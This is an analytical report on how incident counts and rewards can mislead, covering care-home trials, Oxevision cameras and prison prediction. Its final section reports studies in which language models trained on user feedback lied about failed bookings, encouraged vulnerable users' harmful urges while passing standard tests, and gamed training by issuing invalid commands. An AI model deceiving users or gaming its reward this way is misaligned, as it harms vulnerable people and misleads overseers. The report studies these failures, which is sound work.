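The review reduced antipsychotic use, as intended. Among residents who stayed in the trial, 10 of the 20 taking antipsychotics in the review homes had stopped by nine months, compared with none of the 20 in the other homes.

The other outcomes were more complicated. The table compares residents by whether their homes had antipsychotic review and social interaction. Symptoms are scored on a ten-item version of the Neuropsychiatric Inventory, which runs to 120, and higher scores are worse. An odds ratio below 1 means fewer deaths.

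| Additions | Symptom score, compared with neither | Odds ratio for death, compared with neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antipsychotic review only | +7.4 | 0.67 |
| Social interaction only | +5.5 | 0.26 |
| Both | about +5.0 | about 0.36 |

The figures for both additions come from combining terms in the trial's statistical model, so they have no margin of error. The researchers concluded that review alone made symptoms worse and that social interaction cancelled the harm. They based this on a difference of −0.44 points between homes with and without review, among homes that had the social programme. Social interaction may have kept the review from making symptoms worse, but homes with the social programme did worse on symptoms than homes with neither addition, whether or not they had the review.

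It is also hard to blame the withdrawal of drugs for the whole difference. About 118 residents in the review homes had complete drug records, roughly half of them in homes without the social programme. Even if all ten people who stopped antipsychotics lived in those homes, each would have had to get more than 40 points worse to account for the 7.4-point rise in the average. Three people who had severe symptoms before they stopped did get worse by over 20 points on average, which suggests that the drugs had been helping them, but that is far too little to explain the whole difference.

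Some of it may be chance, since each combination of review and social interaction had only four homes. Staff reporting may also have contributed. The assessors didn't know which additions a home had, but they got their information by interviewing staff, who did know and may have become more alert to symptoms after the training.

The best reason to value the social programme is its apparent effect on deaths. After adjustment, 35% of residents died in homes with neither addition, 28% with review alone and 19% with both. The effect of review alone could easily be chance, and in the model, most of the benefit comes from social interaction. The published odds ratio for both additions compared with neither is 0.26, the same as for social interaction alone, but combining the model's terms gives 0.36. Either would be a remarkable effect for an hour of company a week, and I would want to see it repeated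 in more homes before relying on it.

So WHELD is weaker evidence that stopping antipsychotics does harm than its main result suggests. But it shows that the antipsychotic count can halve without residents' symptoms improving. A system rewarded only for lowering that count would also have had little reason to recommend the social programme, which had no clear effect on it.

These results don't cover quality of life, but *Impact of the iWHELD digital person‐centered care program on quality of life* reports a later trial in 149 UK homes that measured it. Over 16 weeks, residents in homes with the programme had a better quality of life on two measures and used 20% less psychotropic medication than those receiving usual care. Agitation did not change significantly overall, so a reward based on average agitation would have missed much of the benefit. The finding may not extend to everyone, because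 *Effectiveness of treatments for people living with severe dementia* describes a trial of person-centred care with antipsychotic review that found no effect on quality of life.

### A robot seal and a plush toy

PARO is a robotic baby harp seal. Using five sensors, its software responds to touch and its surroundings by moving its flippers, blinking and making seal noises. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, tested it with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities. One group had PARO for 15 minutes three times a week, for ten weeks. A second group had the same seal with its robotic features switched off, and a third had usual care. Research assistants handed over the seal and left, so that any effect would come from the seal and not from a person's company.

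The researchers filmed the sessions and asked staff to rate agitation. In the videos, residents with PARO were slightly less agitated than those in usual care, but not significantly less than those with the plush toy. Staff ratings showed no difference between any of the groups, though many staff left the forms incomplete. PARO did better than the toy only on engagement, with residents looking at it considerably more and talking to it a little more.

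A home that judged PARO by how calm it made residents would therefore have little reason to buy it instead of a toy. Lack of calm also wasn't these residents' main problem. When filming began, they were mostly sitting, wandering aimlessly, lying down or asleep, and many would have scored well on a measure that counted incidents. PARO's clearest benefits were that residents were more attentive and, compared with usual care, showed a little more pleasure.

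In the first and fifth weeks, the films also showed more anger with PARO than in usual care. A small group of residents accounted for much of it. They got angry when, for example, the seal interrupted what they were doing, other residents handled it, or a research assistant took it away. Under a reward for calm, a resident who enjoyed the seal and objected to losing it would count against PARO.

The researchers measured engagement as attention to the seal itself, so a machine rewarded for engagement could raise its score by distracting a resident from her visitors or keeping her awake when she wanted to rest.

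The trial doesn't show whether PARO replaced any medication. Moyle and colleagues don't report how drug use changed, although the title of the trial's protocol mentions it. At the start, 86% of the PARO group were taking drugs such as antipsychotics, antidepressants or painkillers, compared with 69% of the toy group and 75% of the usual-care group. Changes in drug use could also have affected the agitation scores.

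### Choosing a treatment and searching for one

In all these trials, researchers chose a treatment because they expected it to help people, then used counts and scores to check whether it did. A system rewarded for a lower count doesn't start with a treatment chosen for that reason, and the trials don't show that it would choose a humane one.

At the wards' starting rates, Safewards would prevent roughly 0.8 conflict events and 0.3 containment events per shift. Suppose, with invented numbers, that extra sedation would prevent two conflict events and add one containment event. Sedation would score 2 points to Safewards' 0.8 if the reward counted only conflict, but 1 point to Safewards' 1.1 if it counted both equally. The better treatment therefore scores higher only if the reward gives containment enough weight.

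Good results often shrink when someone repeats the work. Earlier, smaller studies of PARO had suggested benefits for agitation and depression, but Moyle and colleagues found no advantage over a toy on agitation. Exercise had reduced depression in earlier research but didn't in WHELD. A developer who picks the treatment with the largest recorded effect will therefore be selecting partly for luck, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law.

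None of these five trials could show what happens when the incident count is the reward. To show that, researchers would have to reward some homes for fewer falls, give others only the training, and have outsiders measure residents' activity and drug use in both groups.

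## Evaluations of monitoring systems in wards, care homes and prisons

Companies already sell monitoring systems to hospitals and care homes by quoting the fall in incidents after installation. One of these products is Oxevision, a camera system for psychiatric bedrooms. LBC's *Use of controversial cameras to monitor mental health patients* reports that half of England's mental health trusts, the public bodies that run psychiatric hospitals, have used it. The evidence on Oxevision therefore concerns software in use with patients.

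### What Oxevision detects

An infrared camera on the bedroom wall feeds software that tracks where the patient is and can measure pulse and breathing. The software alerts staff when a patient has spent a long time in the en-suite bathroom or in a doorway, or when several people are in the room. It also shows changes in a patient's routine, such as more time spent in the bedroom.

Staff see this information on tablets and on a screen in the nurses' station. After an alert they can view blurred video and decide whether to go to the room. When they take a pulse and breathing reading, they get up to 15 seconds of clear video without opening the door.

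These alerts pick out places and lengths of time that staff associate with self-harm. They don't detect self-harm itself, so a patient who lies in bed in despair may not trigger any of them.

*Non-contact monitoring to support care in acute inpatient mental health* (Ndebele, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes these functions but doesn't state whether the software learns from outcomes after installation. Even if the software doesn't learn, a trust that renews the contract because incidents fell could select for suppression, as in the earlier product comparison.

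### The Coventry study

Ndebele and colleagues compared four acute wards at one hospital in Coventry. A women's ward with 22 beds and a men's ward with 20 had Oxevision throughout 2019. The researchers chose the other two wards, with 20 beds each, as controls because they were similar, and didn't assign wards at random. They used the trust's incident reports to compare self-harm in bedrooms and en-suite bathrooms in 2019 with 2018.

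| Incidents per 1,000 occupied bed days | 2018 | 2019 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All self-harm, camera wards | 8.89 | 6.94 | −22% |
| All self-harm, control wards | 9.07 | 12.63 | +39% |
| Ligatures, camera wards | 5.01 | 3.61 | −28% |
| Ligatures, control wards | 5.14 | 7.10 | +38% |
| Bathroom ligatures, camera wards | 1.41 | 0.48 | −66% |
| Bathroom ligatures, control wards | 1.77 | 1.86 | +5% |

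The study's main results are reductions of 44% in self-harm incidents and 48% in ligature incidents, both relative to the control wards. Self-harm fell to 0.78 times its earlier rate on the camera wards and rose to 1.39 times its earlier rate on the control wards. Dividing 0.78 by 1.39 gives 0.56, a relative reduction of 44%. The 22% fall on the camera wards alone could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32). Griffiths, Saunders and colleagues (2025), in *Correction*, credit the campaign group Stop Oxevision with arguing that using the 44% figure may therefore overestimate how much the system saves.

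Using the larger figure can be reasonable. If the whole hospital admitted more distressed patients in 2019, self-harm on the camera wards would probably have risen too, and holding it down would be an achievement. But if the control wards happened to admit one or two people who harmed themselves very often, the rise there is no evidence of what would have happened elsewhere.

If the control wards were 95% full, their incidents rose from about 126 to about 175. One patient who self-harmed once a week for a year would account for the whole increase. Ndebele and colleagues still found a significant reduction using a statistical method that allows for differences between patients, though the margin of error runs from 14% to 100%. Such a method cannot establish whether the two control wards were a fair comparison for the other two.

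The bathroom figures are more persuasive. Bathroom incidents fell by two-thirds on the camera wards themselves, so the result depends much less on the control wards, and Oxevision has an alert for long stays in the bathroom. Ligature incidents in the rest of the bedroom also fell slightly on the camera wards, so the incidents don't seem to have simply moved there from the bathroom. But the numbers are small. At 95% occupancy, bathroom incidents fell from about 21 to about seven.

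Other features of the study could bias the result in either direction:

- **Location:** the study counted only bedrooms and their bathrooms. If a patient harmed herself in a corridor or communal toilet to avoid the camera, the bedroom count would improve.
- **Detection:** all 15 staff who answered a questionnaire said the system had revealed incidents they would otherwise have missed. That should raise the recorded count and make the system look worse than it is.
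- **Consent:** 67% of patients on the women's ward and 76% on the men's ward consented, and staff left the system off in the other rooms. The published count doesn't separate the two groups of rooms. If self-harm fell just as much where the system was off, something else probably caused the fall.

One nurse described checking on a patient by camera because the patient might have hidden what she was doing if she heard footsteps. The nurse saw the patient trying to tie something, went in and took it away. This may have prevented a serious injury or a death. The incident count can't show whether anyone then found out why the patient wanted to hurt herself, which matters for her safety the following week.

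Two of the four authors worked for Oxehealth, the company that made Oxevision and now trades as LIO, and disclosed their financial interest. Of the 12 patients who completed questionnaires, 11 said the system reassured them about their safety, but only half thought it could improve their privacy. Ndebele and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a limited understanding of patients' views.

### The retracted study of five trusts

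Kekic, Rose and colleagues (2024), in *Reduced self-harm on acute mental health wards*, reported a 38.9% relative reduction in bedroom self-harm across several trusts. The journal has since retracted the paper, so the figure shouldn't count as evidence that Oxevision works.

The study had data from 12 camera wards and seven control wards at five trusts. According to The Mental Elf's *The enforced use of cameras in patients' bedrooms*, a critique of the study, one trust had five camera wards and no controls, so the combined figure excluded it. The 38.9% therefore came from seven camera wards. One of the remaining four trusts was also in the Coventry study, so the result was only partly new.

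Changes in self-harm at individual wards ranged from a 53.4% fall to a 58.0% rise, and none was statistically significant alone. When the researchers excluded a trust with unusually little self-harm at the start, the combined result was no longer significant. Two camera wards at one trust shared the same control ward. The researchers also excluded 15 outliers, which matters because a few patients often account for much of a ward's self-harm. According to The Mental Elf, an appendix included an analysis with the outliers restored.

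All the authors worked for Oxehealth. By the time The Mental Elf published its critique, people had raised concerns with the journal's editor about an undisclosed conflict of interest.

The Coventry result appears in several places, which can make the evidence look broader than it is. The three sources on room-based sensors that Health Technology Wales identified, one evaluation and two economic studies, all came from the same research team at the same trust. Oxehealth advertises the 44% and 48% figures to British hospitals and states in a footnote that they are relative to control wards. It also advertises 44% less bedroom self-harm to American hospitals, based on two acute units with the same numbers of beds as the Coventry wards.

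### What independent reviewers found

Researchers at King's College London and University College London reviewed 32 studies of cameras and other surveillance technology on mental health wards. King's College London's *Little evidence to support increasing use of surveillance technology* (2024) reports that the researchers rated half the studies as low quality. Nine studies had declared conflicts of interest, and the researchers suspected an undisclosed conflict in another. They found little evidence that the technology reduces self-harm or aggression, or improves care overall. None of the studies examined patients' satisfaction with treatment or their relationships with staff.

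The full review, *The use and impact of surveillance-based technology initiatives*, rates the Coventry study as low quality and an Oxevision study at Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, as high quality. The Broadmoor researchers interviewed 12 patients and 12 staff. Interviews can show how people experience a camera, but they can't measure how much self-harm it prevents.

CQC commissioned its own review from the research company SQW, which examined 68 documents and held 11 interviews. The review, *Exploring evidence regarding vision-based monitoring in inpatient mental health units* (2025), describes the evidence on self-harm as limited and mostly from one study, whose figures match the Coventry results. SQW first reported to CQC in March 2024, so the review may not cover evidence up to its publication in August 2025.

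The same review found some encouraging results on restrictive practices. One trust reported 26% less restraint in four psychiatric intensive care units. A real fall in restraint, with no increase in harm to anyone, would be better evidence of improvement than a fall in self-harm alone. But some people the reviewers heard from considered the cameras themselves a restrictive practice, which a count of restraints leaves out. Some patients' accounts also suggested that the cameras could increase the risk of self-harm or change its form.

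### Remote checks and time with staff

Staff on psychiatric wards check some patients every 15 minutes or every hour, day and night. Opening a door or shining a torch can wake patients who badly need sleep, and checking by camera avoids this. In an earlier evaluation of Oxevision described by Ndebele and colleagues, staff replaced some night-time visits with remote checks and reported no harm to safety. The full review lists 17,299 remote observations over about 755 patient nights, or 23 per patient per night.

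Reductions in one-to-one observation, where a member of staff stays with a patient continuously, are harder to judge. *Economic impact of a vision-based patient monitoring system* reports that one-to-one observation on acute wards fell by 24%, from 2.38 to 1.79 hours per occupied bed day. That is an average of 35 minutes less per patient per day, or nearly 12 hours a day on a ward with 20 patients.

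The economic study counts this as a saving. It could also be good for patients, because constant observation can be intrusive, and The Mental Elf points out that trusts often delegate it to temporary or the least-trained staff. But the number of hours saved doesn't show whether those staff spent the time talking with patients who wanted company, which would have improved the ward, or whether the trust sent them home, which would have taken away what little contact some patients had.

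Money gives a trust a reason to prefer the second. The full review sets out an economic model for a psychiatric intensive care unit, with these savings per patient:

| Source of saving | Saving per patient |
| --- | --- |
| Fewer one-to-one observation hours | £806 |
| Fewer uses of rapid tranquillisation | £223 |
| Shorter night-time checks | £109 |
| Fewer assaults | £60 |
| Cost of Oxevision | −£319 |

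The system would save about £880 per patient with the reduction in one-to-one observation and £73 without it, so a finance manager would gain far more from cutting observation than from preventing assaults. Rapid tranquillisation, the use of fast-acting drugs to calm someone, is a useful balancing measure, but the 40% reduction assumed in the model comes from an unpublished study of one unit.

The five-trust economic study's model of acute wards also applies the full 44% reduction in self-harm. It starts from 9.4 incidents per 1,000 occupied bed days and assumes that the rate falls to 5.2 with Oxevision, although the Coventry camera wards recorded 6.94. The assumption is reasonable only if self-harm on those wards would have risen without Oxevision, as it did on the control wards.

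Alan Simpson, senior author on the King's and University College London review, worries that less direct contact could harm relationships between patients and staff. Priya Singh, a solicitor for bereaved families, said in Channel 4 News' *The mental health patients being monitored by controversial camera system* that seeing a patient move around isn't enough, and that somebody has to go in and ask whether the patient is distressed or wants help.

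### Patients' accounts and the supplier's reply

In Channel 4 News' *Why cameras in mental health bedrooms are under scrutiny*, Loretta, an NHS worker who became a patient, says staff used Oxevision in her care after she had refused consent. To get away from the camera, she moved her mattress into the tiny bathroom and slept there, although the shower came on every couple of hours. On the alert screen, a patient who spends the night in the bathroom would presumably look like one at risk of self-harm, and nothing the system measures would show that Loretta was there because of the camera.

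Georgia, who contributed to a commentary on the King's review, only learned that a camera was monitoring her when a nurse mentioned losing sight of her in the bathroom. One member of staff denied that the camera existed and suggested that she was experiencing psychosis. Her account doesn't establish how common such experiences are, but it shows why staff need to check a patient's complaint about being watched before treating it as a symptom.

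The Lampard Inquiry is investigating the deaths of nearly 2,000 people under the care of mental health services in Essex between 2000 and 2023. One of them was Elise Sebastian, aged 16. Channel 4 News reports findings that staff hadn't checked on her adequately and that her Oxevision monitor was muted. The trust has apologised for failings in her care. Software that learned from dismissed alerts could treat a failure like this as a sign that the alert was unnecessary.

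Sophie Alderman killed herself in August 2022, aged 27. Her mother told the inquiry that she believed the camera had contributed to her daughter's paranoia. According to LBC, campaigners say that staff have relied on the cameras instead of checking in person, and that this contributed to some deaths. Pharmacy.biz reports that an executive of the Essex trust has admitted misuse of the system.

Deaths on monitored wards aren't enough to show that monitoring made death more likely, because trusts install cameras where patients are already at high risk. Deaths on wards are rare, so researchers would have to compare very large numbers of similar patients with and without cameras to estimate the effect.

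Laura Cozens, LIO's head of patient safety, told Channel 4 News that Oxevision "was never designed to replace nurses or meaningful patient engagement." She said LIO supports explicit consent, but that hospitals and clinicians decide how to use the technology. According to LBC, she has also said there were 1,774 incidents in which the system helped staff respond to patients who might otherwise have come to serious harm. The system may have saved lives in some of these incidents, but measuring its effectiveness would also require knowing how many patients it monitored, how many similar incidents it missed, and how many of these incidents staff would have caught anyway.

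UA.News' *Families call for ban on cameras in England's psychiatric wards* reports that Cozens later told the inquiry the available evidence doesn't prove Oxevision is ineffective or unsafe. She is right, since weak studies can miss a real benefit as well as exaggerate one. But trusts have put the cameras in people's bedrooms, sometimes without consent, and a lack of proof that they do harm isn't enough to justify that.

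### Trusts that stopped, kept or extended it

Trusts have reached different decisions about the same product. The Lampard Inquiry's *Summary of Oxevision Comparator Trust Evidence* (July 2026) describes four trusts outside Essex.

North East London NHS Foundation Trust tried Oxevision in a seclusion suite in 2021 and later installed it in the bedrooms of more than a dozen wards. When the contract was due for renewal in 2025, the trust commissioned an internal review. The reviewers found too little evidence that the system achieved its aims, and little evidence that patients' consent was informed and free from coercion. They also thought it could harm personalised care and further restrict vulnerable people. They recommended ending its use in all bedrooms and phasing it out elsewhere.

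The trust stopped using Oxevision in most wards, but a second paper in January 2026 recommended keeping it in seclusion rooms and in section 136 suites, where police can take people who appear to need urgent mental health care. It remains on by default there.

Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust, by contrast, expanded its use of Oxevision, which began with six rooms in 2017. An installation due in June 2026 would bring the system to 25 of the trust's 26 mental health wards. Staff and patients generally gave positive feedback, and patients must normally opt in before staff turn the camera on. But the trust's 2024 analysis of benefits was limited because the trust had lost access to some clinical systems, which made it hard to report outcomes. It therefore had stronger evidence that staff and patients accepted the system than that the system reduced harm to patients.

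East London NHS Foundation Trust uses Oxevision only in seclusion areas, on 13 wards, and doesn't always ask for consent. It argues that people in seclusion are often too unwell or distressed to discuss it, and that waiting could delay safety checks. South London and Maudsley NHS Foundation Trust reported no problems with the system and stopped using it only because one seclusion room closed and one patient's placement ended.

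Cameras in seclusion rooms can be justified because they let staff check someone's breathing when going in might be dangerous. But a person in seclusion has very little company, so each visit matters more to them, and East London itself acknowledges an "ongoing need to guard against substitution for in-person observation". A trust could check for substitution by recording how often staff enter the room and how long they stay, alongside any incidents.

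UA.News reports that lawyers for some bereaved families have asked the inquiry's chair, Kate Lampard, to recommend stopping the use of Oxevision in psychiatric bedrooms across England. She has been considering whether to make interim recommendations.

### Falls sensors in care homes

Claims about falls sensors in care homes are often percentages too. Sensors reportedly reduced falls by 49.2% in five of six homes in a Dorset trial, and one care-home operator claimed in 2026 that it had 80% fewer falls. Percentages like these don't show whether a sensor learns from outcomes, or how much of the reduction it caused.

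Regression to the mean can by itself produce a large drop in recorded falls. Suppose 100 care homes each average 20 falls every six months and differ only by chance. In any six months, the ten homes with the most falls will average about 28. If those ten then buy sensors that have no effect on falls, they will average about 20 in the next six months, and the supplier can report a 29% reduction.

A control group would expose this. If the supplier gave sensors to a random ten of the worst 20 homes, falls would drop by about the same amount in both groups. The Coventry study shows the opposite danger, that most of a reported benefit can depend on what happened in the control group. More homes and random assignment help with both problems.

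Selective reporting can make the figures more dramatic. If an operator has 100 small homes that each average three falls a month, and falls occur at random, about seven or eight homes will have at least 80% fewer falls next month than this month, even with no change in care. The operator could then publish accurate figures from only one of those homes.

Leaving out one home can change the result of a small trial. Suppose each of six homes had 20 falls before installation, and the total for five of them then dropped from 100 to 51, roughly the Dorset reduction. If the sixth home stayed at 20, the reduction across all six would be 41%. If it rose to 40, the reduction would be only 24%. There may be a good reason to report a home separately, such as late installation of the sensors, but its figures should still appear beside the others.

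Even a well-controlled trial could mislead if staff responded to the sensors by keeping residents in their chairs. Like the English falls-prevention trial described earlier, a sensor trial should therefore measure residents' physical activity. It should also record how long staff spend with them and how often they show distress.

### Predicting violence in prisons

Software that predicts violence in a prison would be harder to evaluate than a falls sensor. Acting on a prediction can remove the evidence of whether it was right, as with the intensive-care warnings described earlier.

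Suppose a prison holds 200 people, ten of whom would each assault someone this month. The software flags 20 prisoners, including five of the ten, and officers keep all 20 in their cells for the month. Assaults fall from ten to five, so the supplier can truthfully claim a 50% reduction. But 15 of the flagged prisoners have lost a month of work, classes and company even though they wouldn't have assaulted anyone. The records can't show which 15, because none of the 20 had the chance to assault anyone.

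If the software learns from outcomes and its reward is minus the number of assaults, it will score higher still by flagging all 200 prisoners, because there are no assaults between them when they are all in their cells. Suppose the developer subtracts *c* from the reward for each prisoner whom officers confine. Flagging the 20 then scores −5 − 20*c*, flagging nobody scores −10, and flagging everyone scores −200*c*. The software flags the 20 only if *c* is between 1/36 and 1/4. Below that range it flags everyone, and above it the software flags nobody.

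The prison could learn more by varying how officers respond to a flag. It might randomly assign some flagged prisoners to extra time with an officer they trust and others to the usual response, provided that staff could still separate anyone who posed an immediate danger. Researchers would then compare assaults, injuries recorded by healthcare staff and hours out of cell. They could find that a conversation prevents as many assaults as confinement, which they could not discover if every flag led to confinement.

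A drop in the number of calls flagged by software that searches prisoners' phone calls for threats would be as ambiguous as a drop in complaints, because prisoners who know about the software may stop speaking frankly on the phone. If a man stopped telling his sister that he was afraid of his cellmate, the figures would improve, but the prison would lose a warning that could have protected him.

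## Experiments with language models trained on user feedback

It isn't clear whether any of the monitoring products described above learns from outcomes after installation, but some chat assistants do. These assistants run on language models, software that writes replies to text, and their developers train them partly on users' reactions, such as a thumbs-up. They therefore show what an AI system can learn when it is rewarded for winning people's approval. The evidence comes from both experiments with simulated users and assistants in use.

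### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on ratings from users. The users were simulated, with other language models playing their part. There were four kinds of conversation:

| Conversation | What earned a good rating | What the model learned to do |
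| --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | Support for a harmful urge, such as drinking, gambling or theft | Encourage the urge |
| Booking a ticket or table | No mention that the booking had failed | Lie that it had succeeded, or put the user off booking |
| Advice on trying something risky | The user tries it and enjoys it | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

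In each round of training, the model replied to a new batch of users, who rated it from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as having received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), a training method that makes replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. They repeated the process with the updated model until the ratings stopped rising. A company could do the same with real users by repeatedly releasing and retraining an assistant.

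Llama had had safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all the conversations, although it already tended to agree with users about politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit was thinking of selling medicines from work to pay for tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and suggested how to hide it.

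Some of the set-up was unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always failed, and risky actions always turned out well. Williams and colleagues wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not to measure how often it does. They got similar results with three Gemma-2 models, so the effect isn't specific to Llama, but all four models are small by current standards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that the risk grows as models become more capable.

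The booking task is the closest of the four to a care home. The user approves of the lie because she can't see that the booking failed, much as a care worker might approve of a sedative because she can't see that a quiet resident is in pain. In *Learning on the Job*, by contrast, the system's feedback came from comparing the final state of a database with the correct one, so a false claim of success would not have been rewarded. An empty incident log is more like the user's approval than the database check, because it can also miss a problem that nobody saw.

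### Learning to treat a few users differently

In the first experiments, every user's ratings rewarded harmful replies. Williams and colleagues then repeated the therapy conversations with a mix of users. Even when only 2% were susceptible in this way, the model learned to encourage those users' harmful urges while giving the other 98% appropriate advice.

The model could distinguish susceptible users from the others because each conversation came with notes about the user. The notes described susceptible users as gullible or over-dependent on the therapist, and the others as independent. The researchers tested a model trained on 10% susceptible users with two versions of a man who had been off methamphetamine for three days and wanted a little to get through his shifts. The model encouraged him to take it when the notes called him over-dependent, and discouraged him in the other version.

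To see how this can happen, suppose one round of training has 1,600 conversations, 32 of them with susceptible users. The numbers are invented.

1. The model's replies vary by chance. In four of the 32 conversations, its reply is a little more encouraging than usual, and those users give it top marks.
2. Training uses the best-rated sixteenth, or 100 conversations, as good examples. The four encouraging replies are 0.25% of all conversations but 4% of the good examples.
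3. When the model happens to encourage other users, they rate it badly, and those replies become bad examples. Training therefore makes encouragement more likely only after notes like those of the four users.
4. In the next round, susceptible users get encouraging replies more often. They give the most encouraging ones the highest ratings, so the replies become more extreme.

Nobody has to program the model to look for vulnerable people. Treating the two groups differently simply earns a higher average rating than treating them alike. In this example, also invented, 200 of 10,000 users are susceptible:

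| Policy | Rating from the other 9,800 | Rating from the 200 | Average rating | Harmful replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest with everyone | 8 | 5 | 7.94 | 0% |
| Encouraging with everyone | 2 | 9 | 2.14 | 100% |
| Encouraging only with the 200 | 8 | 9 | 8.02 | 2% |

Suppose the developer releases an update if the average rating hasn't fallen and no more than 3% of replies are harmful. The third policy passes both checks, although it harms every susceptible user. Reading a sample of conversations may not help much either. Someone who reads 50 at random has a 74% chance of finding at most one harmful reply, and a single one could look like an isolated mistake.

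Standard tests also missed the problem in the real experiment. Williams and colleagues gave their trained models two tests of sycophancy (flattery or excessive agreement) and one of toxic language. The scores often didn't change, even when all users had been susceptible during training. When 2% were susceptible, the therapy model scored the same as before training. The tests didn't contain the cues that set off the harmful replies.

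Removing the word "gullible" from the notes would not have stopped the model from targeting susceptible users. In further tests, half the users were susceptible and the researchers made favourite colour the only other difference between the two groups. The model learned to target people who liked red. When the opening messages were identical, it could still pick up clues from the user's next reply. In that case, it behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with the others.

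Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid raters who judge its answers, so it can't adapt to each one. A system in a care home would often be able to tell who is on duty, which is at least as useful for adapting to people as knowing their favourite colour.

### Safeguards that failed or backfired

The researchers first tried mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, the therapy model remained nearly as harmful. But it did better on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on them would have been falsely reassured.

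They also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. This often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was consistently the best. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about success and learned to talk users out of booking instead. The filter often missed this, although its instructions described hiding the error from the user as deceptive. Similarly, penalising sedation in the earlier ward example led the system to use isolation instead.

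In the therapy and politics conversations, the filter removed most of the clearly harmful examples, but the model still learned to behave harmfully from borderline cases that the filter let through.

When asked to explain itself, the model nearly always justified the harmful advice in its written reasoning, usually by appealing to the user's wellbeing. In one deliberately extreme test, the notes said that thousands of doctors were certain methamphetamine would kill the user, yet the model advised against the drug in only one of 20 attempts. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so this doesn't prove that the model intended to deceive. Still, a caring explanation for a suggested sedative would be weak evidence that the suggestion is sound.

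### Feedback from real users

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update had caused the assistant to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and urge impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback probably made the shift toward flattery worse. Other changes, including some to the assistant's memory of users, may also have contributed, so the update doesn't show the effect of ratings alone.

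Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's own tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive user feedback. In an earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

This case complicates the argument for continual learning. Behdin and colleagues argue that developers waste useful feedback if people have to decide when and how a system's policy changes. But here people noticed something the ratings had missed, and the mistake was to overrule them.

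*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports a more controlled test with real users. Meta trained versions of its assistant partly on heart reactions, which users gave to about one message in a thousand. It randomly assigned users to a version trained with no reward for hearts, a small reward or a larger reward.

| | No reward for hearts | Small reward | Larger reward |
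| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from another model trained on expert judgements, not from users. For every 100,000 messages, the larger reward brought about 28 extra hearts and 2,080 extra messages containing "bye".

People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the assistant learned to end conversations. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. In one example, a user was having a bad day, and the model that predicted hearts scored a reply ending with a list of resources higher than one ending with a question about what was on the user's mind. A care system that learned the same habit might end a conversation before a resident mentioned a problem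 with her hip.

Cursor, the company behind the code-suggestion product described earlier, also updates a coding assistant called Composer from live user responses, as often as every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe two ways it learned to exploit its reward. The developers had been discarding examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of the training data. This is the third route to a lower count, and the developers fixed it by treating invalid commands as failures. Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it hadn't written.

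Jackson and colleagues argue that exploits like these are harder to sustain with real users, who want working code and are less forgiving than a simulated test. That seems plausible for programmers, but less so for care workers, who don't bear the consequences themselves.

Developers can also penalise a system for staying silent. *Deep Personalization* (2026) describes a computer assistant that counts an accepted suggestion as 1 and a rejected one as 0. It also looks back for signs on the screen that the user needed help and didn't get it, such as repeating the same operation, and treats its silence as a probable mistake. A resident lying quietly in pain may leave no such signs.

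### Whether the behaviour spreads

A system that learns to exploit its reward in one setting might also behave badly in others. Williams and colleagues found that their models easily carried harmful behaviour to new topics within the same kind of conversation. Some also carried it to a different task. For example, a model trained only to advise on risky actions consistently lied about failed bookings. If this applied to care software, a product that learned to recommend sedatives in one home could do so in the next home that bought it, without further training.

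Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether training on user feedback also affects deception outside the training setting. They had a language model play users of an AI therapist, some with biased or harmful views, and trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the users' ratings. One training method used only the best-rated conversations, while another, KTO, also used the worst-rated ones. They then measured deception on a separate test. The model's deception rate on this test was 26.9% before training.

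| Share of biased users | Deception rate, best-rated only | Deception rate, KTO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 27.9% | 27.9% |
| 10% | 30.5% | 31.1% |
| 20% | 28.8% | 30.2% |
| 50% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 36.5% | 32.2% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that 10% biased users are enough to make a model noticeably more deceptive, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 180 questions, so the rise at 10% with the first method amounts to four or five answers, and the rate falls again at 20%. With no biased users, the two methods have identical results in every category of the test, which suggests that KTO had no separate baseline. The increase when all users are biased is more convincing, at least for the first method. The study didn't test whether the model targeted particular users, so it neither replicates nor contradicts the 2%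 result.

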